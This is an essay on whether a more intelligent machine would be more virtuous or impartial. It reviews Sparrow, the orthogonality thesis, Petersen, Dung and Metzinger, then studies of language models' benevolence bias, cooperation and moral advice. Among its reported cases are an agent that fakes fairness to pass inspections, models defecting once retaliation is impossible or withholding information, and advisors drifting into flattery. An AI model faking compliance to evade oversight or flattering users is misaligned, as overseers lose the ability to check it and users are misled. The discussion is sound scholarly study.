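Even a robot that obeyed every law of war wouldn't be courageous on Foot's account. She denied that a murderer who kills without fear acts courageously, because courage means mastering fear in the pursuit of good ends. The robot has no fear to master, and it would fight just as steadily in an unjust war. Arkin's case for such robots doesn't depend on their being courageous, though, because civilians would have good reason to prefer a robot if it killed fewer of them than human soldiers do.

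### Whether a machine can stand behind its words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that machines can't be ethical, however well they behave. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. With great effort, the doctors could probably give the father ten more years of life, at reduced quality. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults a phone app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, does what it suggests, and sleeps well.

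Sparrow expects us to find this shallow. Nobody would object if a man used an app to calculate the cost of his mortgage, because it doesn't matter who does the arithmetic. But the decision about the father belongs to Adam. If he later feels remorse, it will be for his own decision, and he can't pass it on to the app.

Sparrow follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in thinking that the force of moral advice depends on who gives it. Words that are profound coming from someone who has faced a similar choice can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Someone with moral authority can stand behind her words because of the life she has led and the seriousness we hear in her voice and see in her face. Machines have no such lives, and Sparrow can't see how they could feel remorse, since that would require us to make sense of the idea that guilt could ruin a machine's life or forgiveness could change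 it.

Nikolaj Møller replies with counterexamples in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*. We often judge writers to be wise by reading their books, without seeing their faces. A paralysed veteran who speaks through a synthetic voice can still give good moral advice. We may also have reason to follow someone who has no authority in Sparrow's sense. Møller imagines Henry, a shy man with a stutter, whose superb moral judgement only his family recognises. Anyone who learned of it from them would have good reason to listen to him.

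These examples show that we don't need a face or a voice to recognise good advice. They are less effective against the claim about lives, because the writer, the veteran and Henry have all led one. Møller accepts that relevant experience makes someone a better moral judge, but he adds a second qualification, freedom from distorting influences. If you think someone is harassing a colleague who is also your friend, you might ask an outsider who knows neither of them. A machine could be free of distorting influences even if it lacks relevant experience.

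Sparrow also claims that we can't tell wise machines from foolish ones, but sometimes we can, without looking for a face. An adviser that tells Carla that Dev should pay for the fence, and tells Dev that Carla should, is a bad adviser. Sparrow could call it unreliable rather than foolish, but someone who wants to settle the quarrel has reason to avoid it either way.

His point about remorse is stronger. Arkin's design for a military robot includes a number modelled on guilt, which rises when the robot does more damage than expected and can lead it to shut down some of its weapons. This may be a useful safeguard, but nobody would think the robot was sorry. Sparrow concludes that moral responsibility stays with the people who design and use such machines. *The Testimony Gap* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that machines' lack of responsibility also affects whether their statements can give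 us reasons to believe them.

Sparrow accepts that machines can be better or worse at achieving goals people have set. He can therefore accept that a machine would divide the relief fund more fairly than Amy and still deny that it is a fairer being than she is.

### What "superior" can mean on each account

| Account | Is the machine more virtuous than Bea? | How it could be superior to her |
|---|---|---|
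| Aristotle | No, because it has no appetites or dangers to deal with well | By being above virtue, as the gods are |
| Kant | No, because virtue is strength against obstacles | By having a holy will, if it understands its reasons |
| Foot | No, unless it has a will and its kind has bad tendencies to correct | By not needing correction |
| Driver | Yes, if its fairness is a character trait that does more good | By being more virtuous |
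| Sparrow | No, because it has no life to give its words weight and can't feel remorse | By better achieving the goals people set for it |

The town can call the machine more virtuous based on its record only under Driver's account. Aristotle and Kant allow for something even better than virtue, but a fair division of the money can't show that the machine has it. The record supports calling the machine more reliable, and reliability may be most of what the town needs for dividing a relief fund.

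The accounts differ on what to do when the machine makes a mistake. Suppose it misreads a form and a family spends the winter in a tent. If Bea had made this mistake, she could visit them, explain what went wrong and apologise, and she might lie awake over it. The machine can correct the payment and perhaps explain the error, but an apology from someone who is sorry would have to come from the council that chose the machine.

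## Whether greater intelligence brings impartiality with it

The machine that divided the flood fund was fair only because we imagined it that way. Suppose instead that a town's machine favours the mayor's friends, and an engineer makes it a thousand times more intelligent. Some philosophers think it would stop favouring them, because it would see that they matter no more than anyone else.

The conduct of leading scientists under the Nazis can make it seem plausible that intelligence improves morals, but it is weak evidence. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, recounts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Most leading researchers left Germany and Austria, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg as the best-known exception. But many of those who left were Jewish or had Jewish spouses,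 and the regime had driven them from their posts. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis.

### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is true, and a machine's goal is to help a mayor's friends, an engineer who makes it more intelligent may only make it better at helping them.

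*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The weak version holds that almost every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, and the strong version holds that it is possible in any environment. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for moving from the claim that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible to the claim that it is likely. The weak version is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence must be impartial, but it doesn't establish how often one would be.

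Some critics reject the separation of intelligence from values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls it unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be true of animals, but it is a poor reason to expect impartiality, since a fox's need for food gives it a reason to learn where hens are but not to care about their welfare.

### Petersen's argument from learning a goal

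Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to get from intelligence to ethics using premises that he thinks Bostrom already accepts.

He begins with Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Somebody has to decide whether staples count, and whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts. Perhaps a clip shouldn't count if the machine has turned all the paper into clips and left none for it to hold. No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its goal.

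It is hard to see how greater intelligence could bring impartiality with it. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips can learn an instrumental goal, such as mining ore, by checking whether mining leads to more paperclips. But if it revises its final goal because that goal fails some test, passing the test seems to have been its final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't change our goals unless we already have a further goal.

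Petersen's solution is coherence. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think he has improved, although he had no precise definition of happiness to check his life against. He has made a vague goal more specific by fitting it with his other beliefs and desires. The machine could do the same, for instance by abandoning a clip design that needs a material it has learned does not exist. Coherence can guide such changes, but Petersen thinks it is too formal to be a goal itself.

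But coherence doesn't make anyone good. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who pointed out that someone like the cruel Roman emperor Caligula could aim to maximise suffering and be thoroughly coherent. Petersen therefore needs to show that a superintelligence would have other beliefs that make its coherent reasoning ethical.

### From future selves to other people

Those beliefs are about who one is. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, unless it will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

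The philosopher Sharon Street worked out how such a person would have to live. Her character Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that Hortense's plans are incoherent because they don't treat her as one agent over time, so she isn't a rational person with an odd taste. Bostrom should agree, since he thinks that almost any intelligent agent has reason to make sure its future self keeps its present goals.

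The next question is who counts as a future self. Software can copy itself, swap memories and move between bodies, so Bostrom suggests that it may be better to identify such agents by their goals. Petersen uses "successor" for anything that carries on the machine's goals, whether we would call it the same machine or a descendant. Sidgwick had objected that a sacrifice for my future self differs from a sacrifice for you, since I am the one who benefits later. This objection assumes that there is a definite fact about which future person is me. Petersen thinks that copying undermines that assumption, as Parfit thought his imagined replica on Mars did.

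Petersen then extends the argument from the machine's successors back to its designers. The machine aims its successors at its own goals, so it can see that its human designers aimed it at theirs. To find out what its goal is, it will ask why they wanted paperclips, and this will lead it to make useful ones. Even if its designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on an office supply store, other people shaped her goals too, and the machine will see no sharp line between her goals and theirs. It ends up looking for the most coherent goal in light of what everybody wants, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

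The step from the designer to everybody looks weak, because a distinction can have clear cases without having a sharp line. There is no sharp line between childhood and adulthood, but a five-year-old is clearly not an adult. Similarly, a copy that shares the machine's goals clearly continues to pursue them, while a stranger who has never thought about paperclips clearly does not.

You can also understand why somebody gave you a goal without sharing their reasons. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family's arms company may know what they hoped for and still close it. The machine could likewise treat its designers' hopes as facts about its history rather than as reasons to act.

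Even a machine that consulted everyone's goals might not do so impartially. It could give the mayor's wishes ten times the weight of anyone else's and still arrive at a perfectly coherent plan, because coherence doesn't settle how much each person's goals should count. Identifying with a goal didn't make Hao and Ho's models impartial either, since the models often set up their successors as continuations of themselves.

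Petersen acknowledges an exception for simple goals. If a programmer could specify one exact paperclip, down to its alloy and size, the machine would have nothing to learn, and humanity would be in serious trouble. He suspects that such a simple goal may be unable to support a superintelligence, but he doesn't rely on this. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. A long argument can easily end up with a probability that low, since five independent steps that are each 80 per cent likely have only about a 33 per cent chance of all being true.

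### Reason and the point of view of the universe

Petersen's argument doesn't require any moral facts for the machine to discover. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend a view that does require such facts. The book takes its title from Sidgwick, who found two principles equally rational: that we should promote everyone's good impartially, and that each of us should put our own good first. He never found a way to choose between them.

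De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolution to decide between partiality and equal concern for all. People who looked after themselves, their children and those who returned their favours left more descendants. Natural selection would therefore have made us partial whether or not partiality was correct, so the fact that it seems obvious to us is poor evidence for it. Selection would also have worked against anyone who cared as much about distant strangers as about her own children. Since careful thinkers in several traditions have nonetheless endorsed equal concern for all, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think these thinkers recognised its truth by reasoning. On their account, the capacity to recognise it came with the general ability to reason, much as our capacity for advanced mathematics did.

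If they are right, a superintelligence would reason better than humans do and have no evolved attachment to relatives, so it might accept the principle of equal concern more easily than we do.

The philosopher Guy Kahane objected in 2014 that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument undermines itself. Natural selection also explains why we think pain is bad, because animals that didn't mind injury tended to die young. If an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it should discredit this belief too, and then we would owe everyone's good equal concern without knowing what is good for anyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that we know pain is bad directly, from feeling it. But a father might say he knows just as directly that he should care more about his daughter than about other children. The dispute is about which convictions we should trust once we know their origins, and more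 intelligence wouldn't obviously resolve it.

### Pearce and the egocentric illusion

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, predicts that our own descendants will redesign their biology and reach what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence. He regards partiality as something like an optical illusion. In his view, each person's pain seems uniquely important to them because it is the only pain they feel, but someone who saw the world accurately would know that it is no more important than anyone else's.

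In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, a set of slides, he attributes the illusion to our ancestry, because bias toward oneself, one's people and one's species once helped people to reproduce. He argues that a full-spectrum superintelligence would overcome this bias by taking up every point of view at once. He models this on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. He reasons that someone who felt every victim's pain as her own could hardly enjoy torturing people.

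According to *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), an extract from Pearce's work, such a being would be no more devoted to humans as such than to "Aryans" as such. Pearce is even unsure why it would want meat-eating apes like us to stay as we are.

He grants that a cruel or indifferent superintelligence isn't an obvious contradiction. The kind he describes can't be indifferent, but only because he defines full-spectrum intelligence to include feeling what others feel. Bostrom defines intelligence more narrowly, as skill at prediction and planning. A torturer needs to predict how his victim will react, and can do this very well without sharing any of the pain.

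Shared feeling might not be enough either, because someone who felt all the pain in a hospital ward might run out of the building instead of helping. The argument also doesn't apply to a machine without feelings, however intelligent.

### Metzinger's benevolent machine

In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger described a superintelligence that is free of another bias, our attachment to being alive. In Gloor's summary (*A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*), people build a machine to help them with ethical deliberation, and it comes to understand their values better than they do.

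Metzinger's *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* describes a machine that concludes that reducing suffering must come first. (Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into the world.) Because the machine also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, it infers that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. In this scenario, people can't see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias", which the German version of the essay (2017) compares to what Buddhist philosophers called the thirst for existence. The machine decides to act benevolently.

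This conclusion gives little reason to reject impartiality, because it depends much more on the premise about suffering. Suppose that every future life will contain 30 units of suffering and 70 of happiness, and that two judges both count everyone equally. The judge who counts happiness as much as suffering will find every life worth living, while the judge who ignores happiness will prefer an empty planet. Both are impartial, so their disagreement comes from how they weigh happiness.

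Metzinger's machine lacks our attachment to life, but this makes it a fairer judge of life only if that attachment is a bias. On Kelly's account, the attachment is a bias only if it departs systematically from the correct standard. Whether it does depends on whether our lives are worth living, which is the question the machine was supposed to answer. The attachment's evolutionary origin doesn't show that it is a bias, for the reason Kahane gives. Our aversion to suffering also evolved, and the machine relies entirely on that aversion.

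The thought experiment is therefore not evidence for or against impartiality between people. It also doesn't show that intelligence produces goodwill, because the machine's builders gave it the task of helping them with ethics.

### Knowing what is right and keeping the wrong goal

These arguments are mostly about what a superintelligence would come to believe or feel. Dung argues that it could know everything about morality and still have bad goals.

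The agent whose final goal is to get public housing for its cousins may correctly conclude that the flats should go to the families in greatest need, and it may be able to reconsider its goals. But it will house 40 cousins if it keeps its present goal and two if it adopts a fair one, so changing would be a mistake by the only standard it cares about. Dung gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. If he gave up that goal, he might join the other team, which would be bad for the goal he has now.

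Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable, so a superintelligence surely could. Dung accepts that it could, but argues that in most situations it would have no instrumental reason to act on the answer.

The qualification "in most situations" matters because, if a council inspected the agents and deleted the unfair ones, an agent that wanted to house its cousins might do better by really becoming a little fairer. But that fairness would come from the council's inspections, and a more intelligent agent might find a way to fake it. The counterexamples to orthogonality in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* also depend on the agent's environment, so they count against the strong version but not the weak one.

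Petersen and Dung disagree mainly about what a goal is. Dung's agent has a settled goal and judges every change by it, whereas Petersen's is still working out its goal and so has no settled standard for rejecting a change. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which defends orthogonality, acknowledges that its argument is slightly circular here because it relies on stable final goals being possible. Dung thinks there are some tentative reasons to expect his account to be right for systems built with methods like today's, especially if developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get as much of a chosen reward as it can.

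### Whether moral judgement motivates

Moral realists, who believe that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them, can still disagree with Dung. If such facts exist, a superintelligence might discover them as it discovers facts about physics.

Moral realism alone wouldn't make an intelligent agent act on the moral truth it found. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* lists two more requirements. First, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn the moral truth, which the paper calls moral cognitivism. Second, knowing that truth must compel the agent to act on it. This is a strong form of *moral internalism*, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. The paper calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. In a survey published by David Bourget and David Chalmers in 2014, about 56 per cent of professional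 philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism, but only about 35 per cent accepted or leaned toward internalism.

For a superintelligence to become impartial by discovering the moral truth, that truth must also be impartial. If the truth is that everyone should put their own family first, a superintelligence that discovered and acted on it would not have equal concern for all.

Dung thinks that the argument from realism and internalism misunderstands what internalism implies. It might do so in at least two ways. First, many internalists claim only that moral judgement provides *some* motivation, which other desires can outweigh. Someone who sincerely thinks she ought to visit her lonely uncle may feel some motivation to go and still stay at home. Second, the housing agent may never make a moral judgement in the internalist's sense. It may predict without error which acts are wrong,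 as a tone-deaf critic might learn to predict which songs others will find beautiful, without being motivated by its predictions. An internalist would have to say that it doesn't really judge those acts to be wrong, but it would still be extremely good at achieving its goals, including giving the flats to the cousins.

### What people expect of intelligent machines

Most people seem to expect a more intelligent machine to be a better one. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine experiments with 3,895 participants. In one of them, people in the UK read about an AI called OmegaAI, or a man called Tom, who starts with very low intelligence and becomes superhumanly intelligent. The researchers defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which gave participants no reason to expect better goals. Participants still expected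 both OmegaAI and Tom to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being unbiased and impartial.

The effect on this expected moral motivation was larger for OmegaAI (d = 1.07) than for Tom (d = 0.56). In a similar experiment, people thought AI was less morally motivated than humans overall, so expectations of OmegaAI may have had more room to rise.

These results are evidence about what people expect of machines, not about how machines behave. The expectation may be roughly right at the moment. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable systems now tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety training. Someone who attributes the agreement to intelligence instead will also trust an equally intelligent system that never had that training.

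In the last experiment, participants expected the increase in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

### Kinder answers from larger models

If intelligence itself produced benevolence, we would expect more capable models to give more benevolent answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models lean toward benevolent answers. They described survey respondents to the models, asked the models to answer 406 questions as those people would, and compared the results with real people's answers. Every model leaned toward the more socially approved answer, and all but one leaned toward avoiding harm. The lean was small across all six kinds of benevolence they measured, with an average "win rate" of 0.527 for the kinder side, where 0.5 would mean no lean.

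Among the Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, larger models leaned more. But across models from many developers, those with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, leaned slightly less. The scores explained only 16 per cent of the differences in lean between models (R² = 0.16). The three models with an optional reasoning mode also leaned less when it was on.

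A model's size and its ability can have opposite effects on bias because the bias seems to come mainly from later training. At four of the five sizes tested, Qwen2.5 models that had gone through this training were more biased than those that hadn't, and the gap was widest at the largest size. Perhaps larger models learn more of whatever their developers train into them.

The lean also doesn't measure goodwill, because the models' task was to imitate people, and a model that makes a callous man sound considerate has imitated him badly. More capable models may lean less because they imitate people better. Even when Li and colleagues told three models to play antisocial people, the answers didn't fall below the human average on social approval, helpfulness or avoiding harm. A council that used such a model to predict how residents would treat a hostel for refugees might get an overly hopeful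 answer, and the refugees could be harmed as a result.

### Whether models that reason share less

Economic games test more directly whether a player gives weight to other people's gains. In one public goods game, each of four players can keep £100 or put it into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player who puts in her £100 gets £50 back, and each of the other three gets £50. She loses £50 but the group gains £100, so she would contribute if she counted everyone's money equally.

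In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a game of this form 100 times each, comparing ordinary models with ones designed to reason at length before answering.

| Developer and models | Contributions without extended reasoning | Contributions with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
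| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

Most of these pairs are separate models with different training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single model whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and its contributions barely fell with reasoning on. But Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through the problem in 15 steps, and its rate of contribution fell from 96 to 33 per cent.

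In one trial with fewer steps, GPT-4o wrote its own list of things to consider and ended it with "ensure self-interest", though nobody had told it to put its own interests first. The extra reasoning can serve whatever the model treats as its aim, and a model trained on a lot of economics writing may treat winning the most money as the aim of a game. That didn't help o1 over time. In ten rounds of a repeated game, groups of four o1 players averaged 740 points, while groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932.

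Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar contrast in a longer game in which players could also reward and punish one another. Out of 20 tokens, GPT-4o contributed 13.7 on average and o1-mini 5.4, compared with 18.3 for people in an earlier experiment. But o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 as the researchers raised its reasoning setting from low to medium to high. Even at the high setting, it gave a quarter of its tokens or less nearly 30 per cent of the time, so the average combines generous and selfish play.

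Among newer models, reasoning does not reliably go with selfishness. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. The models were fairly similar in strategic skill, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play once. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. This is roughly what we would expect if orthogonality held among present systems and developers' training choices mostly determined how cooperative a model is.

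A high rate of cooperation isn't always a sign of concern for the other player. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of ten, then never in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in that round. Cooperation also isn't the same as impartiality. Two shops that agree to keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense.

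In most of these games, nobody told the models whose gains to count. But in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximise the group's total revenue, on tasks that required information the other copies held. Sharing information carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini achieved 50 per cent.

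To find out why, the researchers automated parts of the work. o3 reached 95 per cent when software answered every request for information, so it could do the tasks, but only 15 per cent when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. Across all eight models tested, capability explained almost none of the variation in results (R² = 0.025), although a sample this small could miss even a strong relationship. Self-interest can't easily explain why o3 withheld the information, because it gained nothing from it. Yet a small bonus for sharing improved the results of models that had been withholding information, even though sharing had never put them at a disadvantage.

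## What would follow if a machine were more impartial than people

Extra intelligence doesn't seem to make a machine impartial, but developers might be able to train one to be impartial. Suppose they succeed, and a hospital acquires a program that is more impartial than its surgeons when choosing who gets a donated kidney. The program has no favourites among the patients, and swapping two patients' names or races never changes its choice.

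The surgeons could consult the program and still make up their own minds. Or they could defer to it, which means believing its answer because the program gave it. The hospital could also let the program decide, whatever the surgeons believed. A few philosophers have gone much further and argued that people should give way to better machines altogether. Impartiality is a good reason to consult the program, but each further step needs additional reasons.

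### Consulting it

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) includes a transplant surgeon's account of a call he got at 3 a.m. A kidney donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had only a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney before it deteriorated. He was groggy, he had no time to read the patients' charts, and he presumably liked some of them more than others.

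Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to build a program that would tell such a surgeon what he would say if he were better informed, less confused and less biased. They start by asking the public which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney, and they plan to ask doctors and hospital administrators too. In early surveys, almost everyone said that urgency and time on the waiting list should count, and the vast majority said that race, religion and wealth shouldn't. People disagreed about criminal records and dependent children.

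The researchers then describe pairs of patients in which some relevant facts favor one patient and some favor the other. One patient might have waited longer, for example, while the other would live longer after the operation. Participants pick one, or toss a coin if they see no important difference. A learning program can use enough of these choices to estimate how much weight each participant gives to each fact and predict their choice for a new pair.

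The last stage is to correct the predictions. To reduce bias, the researchers would leave out race and other facts that people agree shouldn't count. A postcode can stand in for race, so they would also compare how often otherwise similar black and white patients get the kidney, and adjust the program if the rates differ. To correct for ignorance, they would give participants more information and measure how their answers change. The US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall made a similar argument, that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

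To detect confusion, the researchers would vary the number of facts in each description. If someone gives great weight to a patient's drinking when there are nine facts but hardly any when there are three, the longer description may have confused them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion is hard to tell apart from a sensible response to the six added facts.

Suppose the half-awake surgeon picks Mr Hall, but the program predicts that on a better day he would pick Ms Reid, whose need is more urgent. The disagreement gives him a reason to think again or ring a colleague. If the program had agreed with him, he could have been more confident. In either case, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave the decision to him.

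A program like this can remove a bias only if people recognise it as one. Most of the survey participants said that a history of alcohol abuse should count against a patient, but other people think this is unfair. If the participants' view is a prejudice, the program will reproduce it.

Giubilini and Savulescu propose something similar for everyday choices. Their artificial moral advisor could, for example, help a user who cares about animals but has no time to find out how restaurants' suppliers treat them. It would look up the facts and rank the restaurants by how well they fit her values. It could learn those values by asking her what she would think right in various situations, or she could choose a ready-made version of the advisor, such as a Catholic one. Experts would also build in moral filters so that the advisor never recommended killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu accept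 that killing is occasionally justified, for instance to defend others, and think users should know that the advisor can't help with such cases.

The advisor is disinterested only in that it adds no partiality of its own. If a user tells it to put his interests first, it will, so it could help an egoist pursue his own interests more effectively, within the limits set by the filters. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that people will revise their principles when they see what those principles imply. For example, the advisor might tell a man who wants to do as much good as possible to give away half his income. He might then decide to give a third, or conclude that his principle is too demanding.

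### What people do with moral advice

Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that these proposals misunderstand how people make moral judgements. They say there is no moment when a person is free of bias and can tell the advisor her true values. Her values depend partly on the situation and can change quickly after an experience such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder.

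A defender could reply that the advisor's whole purpose is to steady our judgements, which seems right when a judgement changes only because someone reworded the question. But if a surgeon changes his mind about prisoners after treating one, a program trained on his old choices will keep making recommendations he no longer agrees with. The advisor would have to distinguish a lapse from a real change of mind, which is often hard even for the person concerned.

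People also tend to accept advice that suits them. Liu and colleagues recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest for advice, he has probably chosen one whose answer he can guess. An AI adviser that learned from whether people accepted its suggestions could gradually start telling them what they wanted to hear, as many chatbots already do. Its users might still believe it was impartial.

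Another worry is that people who rely on an AI advisor will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think this danger is overblown and would be outweighed by better decisions. Liu and colleagues think such advisors have better prospects in medicine, where doctors already share principles and hospitals keep a lot of data, though doctors could also lose their ability to judge.

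Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) suggest in *Rage against the authority machines* that designers should build "inspiration and not authority machines". They imagine two colleagues, Sonja and Rahij, considering a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point out of the window and let her see for herself. Similarly, an authority machine would tell you to order the vegan pizza, while an inspiration machine might ask why you would choose it over the steak. Someone who works out the answer herself understands the reasons for it, so she can apply them to new cases even when the machine isn't available.

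If we use a machine in this way, its impartiality matters less, because we don't take its word for anything. Landes and colleagues point out that even a joke can inspire someone. In their example, Rahij always teases Sonja about messing up her statistics, and one day this prompts her to find a real mistake. But where the machine directs our attention still matters. An adviser that only asked about Mr Hall's children could influence the surgeon without asserting anything.

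Landes and colleagues want moral advisors to make their users better people, and asking questions may well be the best way to do that. But Ms Reid's interest is in getting the kidney she needs, and at 3 a.m. there is no time for a Socratic dialogue about who should receive it.

### Deferring to it and the checking problem

It can be reasonable to defer to something we don't understand. Drivers follow satellite navigation because it has usually got them where they wanted to go. A surgeon who deferred to the kidney program would have no comparable outcome to check it against. He would have to judge whether the program was more impartial than he was, and his own partiality could distort that judgement.

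Liu and colleagues connect this with the problem of the criterion, which they trace to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. To tell good moral advice from bad, we need to know what good advice is, and if we already know that, the advice is largely redundant. As stated, this argument would also imply that most teachers are redundant, but we can often recognise a good answer that we couldn't have found, as with a crossword clue. We can also test for bias by swapping the names in two patients' files and seeing whether the program changes its choice, even if we don't know which patient should get the kidney.

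A test like that covers only features we already consider irrelevant. Suppose that nearly everyone cares too little about prisoners, and a hospital panel is testing two programs that decide which of two patients gets a kidney. It uses 100 pairs of patients, 20 of which include a prisoner. Program A counts prisoners equally, and program B shares the panel's prejudice. B agrees with the panel in all 100 cases. A agrees in 92, and in the other eight it gives the kidney to a prisoner when the panel wouldn't. The panel buys B because it scores the programs by how often they agree with its own choices.

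Giubilini and Savulescu discuss a related difficulty, the "bootstrapping problem". They think it is easier to assess a program than our own dispositions, because we don't have to look inside ourselves. But they concede that we would assess the advisor's answers by the same moral criteria we gave it.

The hospital could judge program A's fairness more reliably by using several panels with different loyalties. If former prisoners, victims of crime and nurses each wrote test cases and found that the program treated people fairly, a single prejudice would be less likely to explain all their verdicts. Using several panels wouldn't expose a prejudice they all shared, such as one in favour of human beings.

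Relying on a single expert is a poor alternative. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from one ethicist's verdicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that it couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so a doctor who deferred to MedEthEx would have been deferring to its trainer. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that plans for artificial moral experts also assume that moral expertise exists and that we can put it into a machine.

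### How people rate a machine's moral judgements

The checking problem would be less serious if people could easily recognise good moral judgement. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs, was or wasn't wrong. University students had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. Without knowing this, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the author seemed.

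Few people doubt that armed robbery is wrong, so participants were mostly judging how well each author explained a verdict they already accepted. The students were also not moral experts, since they were taking an introductory philosophy course.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Participants who compared the answers without knowing who had written which found GPT-4's more useful 57 per cent of the time. The 11 academics and clergy among them chose GPT-4 about as often as the rest did, but there were too few of them to show a clear preference.

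In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew.

| What participants saw | Preferred the human adviser |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 46.3% |

Seeing the actual answers made a much larger difference than hiding who had written them.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants, who were more averse to getting moral advice from AI than from humans. They particularly disliked advice based on utilitarian principles, such as sacrificing one person to save several, whether it came from a human or a machine. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human. Utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally,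 so some people might distrust a very impartial adviser because of its impartiality.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people to guess whether a human or an old GPT-3.5 model had written a moral judgement. People agreed less with judgements they believed came from AI, whoever had written them. This may reflect prejudice against machines, or some participants may have disliked a judgement first and then guessed that a machine had written it.

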